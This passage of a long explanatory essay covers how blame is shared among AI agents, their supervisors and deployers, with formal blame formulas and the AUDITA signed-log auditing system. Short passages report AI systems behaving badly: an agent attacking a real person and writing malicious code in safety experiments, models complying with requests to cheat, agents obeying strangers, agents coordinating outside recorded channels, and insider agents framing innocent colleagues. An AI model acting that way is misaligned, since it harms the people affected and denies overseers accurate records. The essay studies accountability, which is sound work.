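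List extended the argument to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He reasons that if a company can be a moral agent without being conscious, an AI system might qualify too. He suggests allowing autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act as moral agents or if someone has agreed to bear liability for them. But Danaher points out that people are rarely satisfied with blaming an organisation. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers punished, not just their companies.

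### Personhood as a bundle of duties

Most of these arguments treat moral agency as a fact about agents to be discovered. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as something societies grant because it is useful. On this view, a community can assign the rights and duties of personhood separately, so an agent could face sanctions without getting a vote, or sign contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

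Their main precedent for imposing duties is maritime law. A ship can cause great damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. Nobody has to believe that the ship did wrong. They cite New Zealand's Whanganui River as a precedent for granting rights. It became a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of struggle, in recognition of its place as an ancestor of the local Māori.

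Leibo and colleagues apply the ship example to an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone years later, there may be no owner to sue, but a court could seize its money or stop its software. This only works if the agent has a stable identity, perhaps through registration or a cryptographic address. A cryptographic signature like those some of OpenAI's agents used isn't enough, because it doesn't give a court anything to seize.

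This approach could give a victim someone, or something, to take action against. It doesn't establish that the agent deserves blame, and Leibo and colleagues don't think personhood rests on any deeper fact. Krook considers holding agents responsible for crimes and finds the idea unsatisfying in practice. Treating the five charging agents as persons would also overlook the people who matter most, their owners and makers, all of whom are known. None of the agents has money of its own, and treating them as persons would make it easier for the companies to say that the agents should answer for the power cut instead of them.

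## How much responsibility can a human supervisor carry?

Companies often try to avoid a responsibility gap by naming a person who must approve or oversee what their agents do. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advised organisations to "name a human accountable for every decision" and to make developers and deployers share the responsibility. But an organisation may only name a person, because that is much easier than dividing responsibility among several companies.

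Naming a human supervisor settles who owes an explanation when agents make mistakes, but whether that person deserves blame depends on what they could know and do.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time to check the agents' work, information that would reveal a mistake, the competence to recognise one, and the power to stop the action. Suppose the agents in the invoice example handle 600 invoices a day, and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 20 hours. An employee who works eight hours can check at most 240, and must either approve the rest unread or leave them unpaid.

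More time wouldn't help an employee who sees only the reading agent's summaries, because the summary of a good forgery looks like the summary of a genuine document. Better information wouldn't help under the deployer's either-or rule, because the money goes out if the checking agent approves, whatever the employee decides. Engineers call this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which someone has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out.

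Teams of agents are harder to supervise than single agents. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, points out that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so mistakes spread and are hard to trace. The supervisor also has more plausible-looking material to check, and may start to approve it without reading it. Even the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face couldn't read most of the records, and someone watching the attack as it happened would have had far less time.

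### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted people to stay in charge of autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control", but few of them said exactly what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions that any such system must meet:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the morally relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. If those facts or reasons were different, it would behave differently.
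- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who helped to design or operate it.

A system can give the right answers by relying on the wrong features. One program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. An agent that recognises genuine invoices by their layout will do well until a forger copies the layout. Mythos 5 failed in a different way in UK AISI's experiments, where it attacked despite evidence that the target was a real person.

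Tracking doesn't require a person to approve every action. Suppose payment software blocks payments to a supplier's new bank account until the supplier confirms the change. The software responds to a good reason for caution, even if the person who wrote the rule isn't watching. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers as well as operators. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control, even though they take part in every decision.

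Tracing bases responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drink before driving. In the same way, a pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let them do their job. The pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so they may be responsible instead. An employee who is told to approve 600 invoices a day should object, but the manager who set the number is more responsible.

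Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how reliable a system must be and whose reasons should count when people disagree, as the four researchers sharing a computing budget did. They also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Tracing is a requirement for designers, so it doesn't show that every system already in use has a responsible person. For example, nobody had meaningful human control over the five charging cars as a group.

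### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a person who takes the blame in this way protects the machine, or at least the reputation of the company behind it.

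In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

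A supervisor can deserve some of the blame and still be given blame that belongs to others. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But it also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when automation nearly always works.

Experiments suggest that the presence of a supervisor changes how people distribute blame. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer, and blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, when an AI was supervised rather than fully autonomous, participants held the supervisor more responsible and the other people and companies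 connected with the AI less responsible. A company that adds a supervisor may therefore attract less blame, whether or not the supervisor can do anything useful.

*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, however, found in three studies with 628 participants that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine, and that the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. How much people blame a supervisor may therefore depend on whether they learn what else went wrong.

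### Measuring what a supervisor adds

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a system's decisions. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the action finally taken. The person's share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *H*(*Z*) measures how uncertain we are about the action beforehand, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) how uncertain we still are once we know the recommendation. If the person always follows the machine, knowing the recommendation removes all the uncertainty and the share is 0. If the person's choices have nothing to do with the recommendation, the share is 1.

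Suppose an agent recommends paying half of all invoices and rejecting the other half, and an employee makes the final decision. The agent isn't very good, so the employee overrules a quarter of its recommendations of each kind. Half the invoices still get paid, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits,

which makes the employee's share 81%. The company then buys a better agent, and the employee finds reason to overrule only 5% of its recommendations. The same calculation now gives 29%. The employee has the same job title, the same duty and the same right to overrule, but a much smaller influence on what happens.

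Douer and Meyer also modelled an ideal supervisor who knows exactly how accurate the machine is and wants the same things as its designers. If the machine is more than twice as good as the supervisor at telling the two kinds of case apart, the supervisor's share falls below 20%. If the machine is three times as good, the share is close to zero. The share is larger when the supervisor and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because the supervisor then has a reason to overrule even a very accurate machine.

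The formula measures how independent a supervisor is, not how good they are. A supervisor who ignores the agent and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. One who overrules 1% of the recommendations in the invoice example has a share of 8%, even if that 1% includes every forgery. A careful supervisor who checks everything but finds nothing to correct has a share of zero. A supervisor with a small share was therefore not necessarily careless or useless, and one with a large share doesn't necessarily deserve blame.

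The share is also an average over many decisions, while an inquiry usually concerns one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) assesses responsibility for a single event by comparing the supervisor's judgement of the situation with the judgement that the machine's information alone would have supported. The closer the two are, the less the supervisor's own information contributed.

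### How people see their own contribution

Real supervisors differ from ideal ones. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to play quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it was a defective item or a sound one. Defective items were longer on average. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. Half the students had a harder task, because the lengths of the two groups overlapped more. Every student worked with a weaker machine, which was right 69% of the time, and a stronger one, which was right 87%.

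| Student's task | Machine | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

The students mostly came close to the ideal, except when they had the harder task and the stronger machine. In that case, they overruled the machine far too often and did worse than it would have done alone. So a conscientious supervisor who wants to make a difference can make the results worse.

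The students noticed that they contributed less with the stronger machine. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the harder task rated their contribution at 4.3 with the weaker machine and 2.5 with the stronger one.

Observers noticed less of this difference than the people doing the task. In a later experiment with 30 pairs of students, one student did the harder task while the other watched (Douer and Meyer, 2020, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*). Those doing the task rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weaker machine and 2.5 with the stronger one, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers were students, but Douer and Meyer report that managers in a factory control room also overestimated their operators' responsibility for bad outcomes. A manager may therefore blame an employee who was right to trust the machine.

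People may feel as responsible when they work with a machine as when they work with another person. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had participants decide how to divide money, sharing the decision with either a human or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt.

### Explaining decisions the AI made

Some employees have to defend an AI system's decisions without being able to change them. Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management for a paper due at a conference in November 2026, according to SmarterArticles. In some jobs the AI was an assistant, and a professional such as a doctor still made the decision. In others it acted as a manager, and workers had to justify any departure from its schedule. Workers had the least control relative to their responsibility when the AI system made the decision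 itself, such as refusing a loan, and they had to explain it to the customer.

These workers are accountable for outcomes they don't control. Even when they are polite and well informed, they can't give reasons that the system doesn't provide. They told the researchers they needed explanations they could pass on and a way to report circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. The researchers chose the 16 workers for contrast and didn't interview managers, engineers or customers, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But in a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, also reported by SmarterArticles, Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues found employees in the same position.

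Longer chains of agents may make this worse. In a 2026 framework published in *Digital Society*, "responsibility cascade" describes how moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent workflow. In the invoice example, the checking agent might rely on the reading agent's record, and the employee might rely on the checking agent's approval. The employee would then give final approval with the least direct knowledge of the invoice.

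### Cheating by delegation

The supervisors discussed so far wanted their agents to behave well, but a person can also use an agent to avoid doing something dishonest personally. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. A participant who saw a two and reported a six gained four cents by lying.

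The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave their instructions:

- **Reporting in person:** about 95% were honest.
- **Writing explicit rules**, such as "if the roll is two, report two": about 75%.
- **Choosing example data** from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player: about 50%.
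- **Setting a dial** between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit": about 15%.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. People using the dial could profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. They asked the model to cheat about as often as they asked the human, or slightly more often. When told to cheat fully, the human agents complied about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the models complied about 60–95% of the time. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their rates may not hold for current models, but the results for people are less likely to be out of date.

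The stakes were a few cents, and delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found the opposite effect in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Even so, the dial resembles the way people instruct real agents, including the sellers' agents that Anthropic told to maximise profit. Someone who chooses "maximize profit" in the die game can say they never asked for a lie. The vague instruction obscures their responsibility but doesn't reduce it, because they know what the setting is likely to do and could have chosen another. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let people easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an order.

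### When supervision works

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), until recently the best overall evidence on people working with AI, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than people alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so people are now more accurate than the AI on fewer tasks.

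Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies they counted told participants the right answer after each case. In those studies, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and in the rest they did slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice: a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. An explanation may sound convincing even when it is wrong, and feedback lets people find out whether it was right.

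No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else may explain the difference. Feedback also isn't always enough. The students in Douer and Meyer's study learned after every decision whether they had been right, and those with the harder task still overruled the stronger machine too often.

Feedback at work is often lopsided as well. An employee who rejects a genuine invoice will soon hear from an angry supplier, but one who approves a forgery may not find out for months, if ever. The employee would then wrongly learn to approve more. A deployer could correct this by mixing in test forgeries and telling the employee afterwards which ones they missed.

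A supervisor who is less accurate than the machine can still help by having the authority to refuse or by knowing something the machine doesn't. The maintainer who refused Mythos 5's malicious code could keep it out of the project because the agent needed that person's consent to add it. In the invoice example, the agents may be better at reading invoices, but an employee who phones the supplier can learn something that isn't on the page and discover a forgery both agents missed.

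The deployer could therefore give the employee a smaller job and more control over it. Suppose the software holds back only invoices with new bank details, about a dozen a day. The employee sees the original document and the old account number, phones the supplier on a number already on file, and must approve each of these payments before it is made. An employee who skipped the call and approved a forgery would deserve much of the blame. The deployer would still be responsible for any forgery that its rule did not send to the employee.

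## Can each party's share be calculated and traced?

When several parties contribute to a loss, there are formulas for calculating how much of it each should be responsible for. Different formulas give different answers, and all of them depend on which parties and alternatives are included. They also require reliable records of who did what.

### Three rules for one loss

In the invoice example, let *M* stand for the reading agent's mistake, *C* for the checking agent's approval and *E* for the employee's approval. The loss occurs if

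*M* and (*C* or *E*).

This model assumes that nobody would have approved the invoice if the reading agent had recognised the forgery. It leaves out the paying agent, which pays any approved invoice.

Under the **"but for" test**, an act counts as a cause only if the loss wouldn't have happened without it. The reading agent's mistake counts, because there would have been no loss without it. Neither approval counts, because the other approval would have released the money anyway.

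**Degree of responsibility.** Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1. The reading agent's mistake is also already decisive, so its degree is 1. The checking agent's approval becomes decisive only if the employee refuses, which is one change, so its degree is 1/2. The employee's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason.

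These degrees measure how close each party came to deciding the outcome. They can't be shares of the loss, because they add up to 2 rather than 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The **Shapley value**, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides the whole loss among the parties. To calculate it, one imagines correcting the parties' conduct one at a time, in every possible order, and notes whose correction prevents the loss in each order.

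| Order of correction | Whose correction prevents the loss |
|---|---|
| Reading agent, checking agent, employee | Reading agent |
| Reading agent, employee, checking agent | Reading agent |
| Checking agent, reading agent, employee | Reading agent |
| Employee, reading agent, checking agent | Reading agent |
| Checking agent, employee, reading agent | Employee |
| Employee, checking agent, reading agent | Checking agent |

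A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its correction prevents the loss. The reading agent's share is 4/6, and the checking agent and the employee have 1/6 each.

### The missing deployer

The deployer chose the rule that either approval was enough, but it has no share because it isn't in the model. If we add the deployer, we also have to decide what it could have done instead.

Suppose the deployer's alternative was to require both approvals. That change alone wouldn't have saved the money, because both reviewers approved the payment. But the money would have been saved if any two of the deployer, the checking agent and the employee had acted differently. The deployer's degree of responsibility is then 1/2.

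Now suppose its alternative was software that blocks payments to a new bank account until the supplier confirms the change. If the forger used a new account, this would have prevented the loss by itself. The deployer then passes the "but for" test and has a degree of 1. Its Shapley share also changes:

| Deployer's alternative | Deployer | Reading agent | Checking agent | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
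| None (left out of the model) | – | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Require both approvals | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Block unconfirmed accounts | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The deployer did the same thing in all three cases. To choose between the rows, we have to judge what a careful deployer would have done, and we can't work that out from the formula.

### Choosing a formula

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several formulas for dividing blame among agents that make a series of decisions together. It restates a known result that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole loss, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and a party's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they all grow. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every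 combination of the other parties, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the parties could be added. In the three-party invoice example, the Banzhaf shares are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 125% of the loss.

A different fault of the Shapley value is that a party's share can rise when its conduct improves. Suppose ten forged invoices arrive and the checker is careless. If the reading agent forwards the original documents, the checker spots none of the forgeries, though a careful checker would spot all ten. If the agent instead filters the invoices itself and sends only summaries, it catches one forgery, but even a careful checker couldn't find the other nine from the summaries.

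If the agent forwards the documents, ten forgeries get through and its share of the blame is 0.5 forgeries. If it filters them, only nine get through, but its share rises to 4.5 because even a careful checker could no longer catch those nine. The calculation therefore assigns more blame to an agent that limits the damage from a careless colleague. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a formula that avoids this but leaves some of the blame unassigned.

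### Belief, cost and intention

A party's share of the outcome doesn't account for what the party knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

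Suppose the employee thinks there is a 2% chance that an invoice is a forgery the reading agent has missed, and that the checking agent approves half of such forgeries. The employee's approval would have a degree of 1/2 if the checking agent also approved and 1 if it didn't. The degree of blame is

0.02 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.015.

If the employee had ignored a warning from the bank that should have raised the 2% to 40%, the result would be 0.3. The formula works with either figure, so whoever applies it must first decide whether to use the beliefs the employee had or should have had.

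Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the cost of acting differently. Let *p* be the probability of harm given what someone did, *p′* the probability given an alternative, and *c* the extra cost of that alternative. The blame relative to that alternative is

(*p* − *p′*) × (*N* − *c*)/*N*,

or zero if the alternative was no safer. *N* sets how much cost matters, and a larger *N* makes it matter less. The person's blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative. We don't usually blame someone for failing to save a stranger if the only way to do it was to die.

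After the bank's warning, the employee could have phoned the supplier and refused the payment. Refusing would have helped only when the checking agent also refused, so the probability of a loss would have fallen from 40% to 20%. If the call costs a tenth of *N*, the employee's blameworthiness is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. But if the employee is certain that the checking agent approves everything, refusing makes no difference, so the employee's blameworthiness is zero.

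Everyone in a group can escape nearly all blame this way. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns each of them almost no blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blame first. They compare what happened with what the members could have achieved by coordinating, reduce the blame if coordination would have been difficult, and use the Shapley value to divide the result among the members. If the fishermen could easily have made an agreement, the group's blame is close to 1, and each of 100 identical fishermen gets about 1/100. The group's blame is small if no two of them spoke the same language.

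By this method, five companies that didn't know about one another's charging agents would share little blame for the failed transformer, while five neighbours who had been discussing the transformer would share much more. But somebody has to estimate how hard it would have been to coordinate, and Friedenberg and Halpern concede that it may be impossible to build a full model of how a group might coordinate.

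Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate intention from blame. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have had no reason to act if it were going to happen anyway. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, although he can be to blame for both deaths. Likewise, an employee who skims a forged invoice to save time doesn't intend the loss, but the forger does.

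This definition requires knowing how much a person values each outcome, and nobody can directly measure such values in a language model. UK AISI changed the facts in Mythos 5's notes to see whether it would still attack, but experiments like this give only indirect evidence of a model's values.

### Decisions with no responsible member

Suppose three agents vote on whether to pay an invoice. Payment requires that the goods arrived, the price is correct and the account is genuine.

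| | Goods arrived | Price correct | Account genuine | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Don't pay |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Don't pay |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Don't pay |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |

Every agent thinks the group shouldn't pay, but the group will pay if it votes on each question separately. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It can leave a responsibility gap, or void. Responsibility may also be fragmented, with different members responsible for different parts of the decision. Here, a different pair of agents supported each of the three findings.

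Braham and van Hees proved in 2018 that a procedure for decisions of this kind can avoid both gaps and fragmentation only if it is a dictatorship, in which one member determines the outcome. Jiang and Naumov write in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) that the 2018 proof counts members as responsible if they didn't take the most effective action to prevent the outcome. Under a stricter test, which counts members as responsible only if they could have guaranteed prevention, hardly anyone in such a group would ever be responsible.

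Naumov and Tao applied the stricter test to a wider class of decisions with several steps. They found that when everyone can see all earlier moves, a procedure has no gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the decision unfolds, at some step one member can guarantee either outcome. When some moves are hidden, the exact condition lies between two versions of this requirement that also account for what members know.

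A dictator in this sense may be an employee with the final say on every payment. Formally, there would be no responsibility gap, even if that employee received 600 invoices a day and had no time to read them. The theorems cover the power to decide, but blame also depends on whether the person had a fair chance to use that power. Jiang and Naumov also caution that results about dictatorship hold only for the kinds of procedure for which they were proved.

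Diffusion, in the formal sense, means that two or more parties are responsible for the same outcome because each could have prevented it, whatever the others did. For example, if the fish in a river die only when two factories both pollute it, and both do, each factory is responsible.

Under the deployer's either-or rule, only the reading agent could have guaranteed that no money was lost, which leaves a responsibility gap if AI agents can't bear responsibility. If the rule had required both approvals, the employee could also have guaranteed it, which would close the gap. But the checking agent could have guaranteed it too, so anyone who counts AI agents as responsible would find formal diffusion. Experiments like those of Srinivasan and colleagues would be needed to tell whether either reviewer would then become less careful.

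Making people act in turn can remove a gap, as with the dance team, but it can't remove diffusion that already exists when they act at the same time. Checking a large procedure for gaps is also hard. For every harmful combination of actions, someone must find a party with a safe alternative and confirm that it would have prevented the harm whatever the parties acting later did. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete and that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete. No known method solves either problem efficiently as the number of parties grows.

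*Higher-Order Responsibility* offers a way to identify a responsible party even when there is a gap, by looking for whoever could have prevented the gap. Suppose the charging agents book in turn and three cars are already in the 2 a.m. slot. The fourth agent can't protect the transformer on its own, but by waiting it could ensure that the fifth would be responsible for any failure. If the fourth books instead, it has "second-order" responsibility.

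If nobody is responsible at the second order either, the search moves to the third, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties act once each in a fixed order, someone is responsible by the *n*th order at the latest. The proof assumes that each party knows what the earlier ones did, but the real charging agents didn't know this. A party can also be responsible in this sense because of a power it had, even if it had no idea that a neighbour depended on an oxygen machine.

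### Is there a limit to accountability?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can divide responsibility among individuals at all. They require four things of any division:

- A party with no causal effect on an outcome has no share in it.
- A party's share can't exceed the probability that it could have assigned to the outcome, given what it did and knew.
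- At least one party has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include both people and AI agents. It assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would approve and what the agent chooses for itself, that a party can foresee an outcome if and only if that party affects it, and that the loop settles into a single stable state.

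Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop, and *n* the number of parties in the smallest loop. They argue that some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, and that none of these parties can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. The shares then add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*), which is less than 1 whenever

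*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three parties, the threshold is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, each party can have at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is left over.

No real system is known to have crossed this threshold. In the paper's three worked examples, a medical system scores 0.175 and a trading system 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67. The third, a system for elected officials, has no feedback loop. The trading system crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its autonomy. They also tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent.

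The requirements themselves are also too strict. Suppose a driver takes a 1% risk of killing a pedestrian and kills one. The second requirement limits the driver's share to 1%, so the shares can't add up to 100%, even though no AI is involved. Like Matthias's argument, this standard requires more foresight than blame usually does.

The theorem's limit on how much people can foresee is also doubtful. The limit would be zero at full autonomy, but someone who can't predict a single trade can still expect a trading system that loses money every day to lose money tomorrow. The argument also works only if nobody outside the loop affects the outcome, including the deployer, who built the loop and could have built it differently. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that real agent systems are beyond accountability.

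### Finding the agent and the step

All of these calculations depend on facts that someone has to recover from a record. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 records of tasks that teams of agents failed. For each record, the model must name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Du and Chen report in *Audita* (2026) that the best methods found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

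Du and Chen ran the test again with the open model Qwen2.5-72B. Going through the record one step at a time found the agent most often (51.1% of cases), and repeatedly halving the record found the step most often (33.7%). Identifying the step has become easier, but the model still missed it in about two out of three cases. Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do much better.

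The Who&When benchmark assumes that each failure has one culprit, and a better model wouldn't fix that. In 58.7% of its records, an agent assigned to verify or coordinate the work stayed silent through the decisive mistake, but the benchmark doesn't count that agent as responsible. In the invoice example, a model would have to name the reading agent and ignore both approvals to get a perfect score.

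### Signed records and graded blame

Du and Chen's system, AUDITA, combines a protected record with Chockler and Halpern's degrees. Each agent signs its messages with a private digital key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, a recorder turns the new messages into a short digital fingerprint, links it to the previous one and publishes it. If anyone later altered a message, its batch would no longer match the published fingerprint, so the other parties could detect the change.

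After an accident, AUDITA first excludes any act whose effect never reached the outcome. It grades the remaining acts, then reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the harm becomes less likely. It then compares each party's conduct with duties that the operator registered in advance. Its report lists the duty, the breach, the causal contribution and the harm separately. If an employee followed every rule and still approved a forgery, the report would show that the employee contributed to the harm but breached no duty.

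Du and Chen tested AUDITA on teams solving school mathematics problems. They measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, so lower scores are better. Without seeing the answers to the problems, AUDITA scored 0.159, compared with 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. With a smaller model, the Shapley value did better than AUDITA (0.041 against 0.111). The comparison favours AUDITA because the "correct" grades came from the same definitions of cause and duty that it uses. The results therefore show that AUDITA can apply those definitions, but they don't establish that the definitions are right.

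In 300 simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault, AUDITA assigned no blame. The language models used as judges always blamed someone, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". A company that asks a chatbot who caused an accident may therefore get a name even when no one is to blame.

The signatures also protected innocent parties. When Du and Chen added forged messages to an unsigned record, the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts. Forgeries in the signed record had no effect because they failed verification. Deleting messages made the grades less certain but never cleared a guilty party.

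An insider with a valid key can make an innocent agent a real cause of harm. For example, it can follow the rule "if my colleague sends a message, cite it and do harm; otherwise behave well", which makes the colleague's message a cause of the harm. Du and Chen staged 600 insider attacks using methods of this kind, and every one made an innocent agent a real cause. AUDITA still assigned no blame to these agents, because none had broken a duty, and it identified the attacker each time.

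### What a record can't settle

AUDITA's guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the agents exactly, nobody has stolen a key and the agents influence one another only through recorded messages. OpenAI's agents broke the last condition when they improvised a message board. In Du and Chen's simulations, leaving 31% of the coordination unrecorded hid some of the responsibility but didn't shift any of it to innocent parties. Many commercial models also answer slightly differently each time, so rerunning them can provide only statistical evidence. Du and Chen haven't yet tested the system on physical robots or agents in commercial use.

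Simpler records can establish narrower facts. An agent identifier can show which copy of a model acted and who was running it. An identifier for the model alone would help little when 1,200 copies share a message board. A signed delegation is a statement from a person or company that a particular agent may do certain things, such as pay invoices of up to $5,000 until Friday. If the agent pays $100,000, the delegation proves that it exceeded its authority. If the delegation had no limit, investigators would look at whoever signed it. An activity log records what the agent read, wrote and did, and when.

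In the invoice example, these records could show that both reviewers approved the payment, in which order they did so, and whether the employee opened the original document, but not whether the employee should have phoned the supplier. A valid signature also doesn't prove that the right person was directing the agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents obeyed strangers, and an agent that does so would still sign its actions with its own key.

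Du and Chen prove more generally that if agents can make honest mistakes while following their duties, no test based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every wrong output that caused harm. To catch them all, the auditor would have to work out the right answers itself. For example, a log may show that the reading agent followed its procedure, but someone still has to call the supplier to find out whether the invoice was forged.

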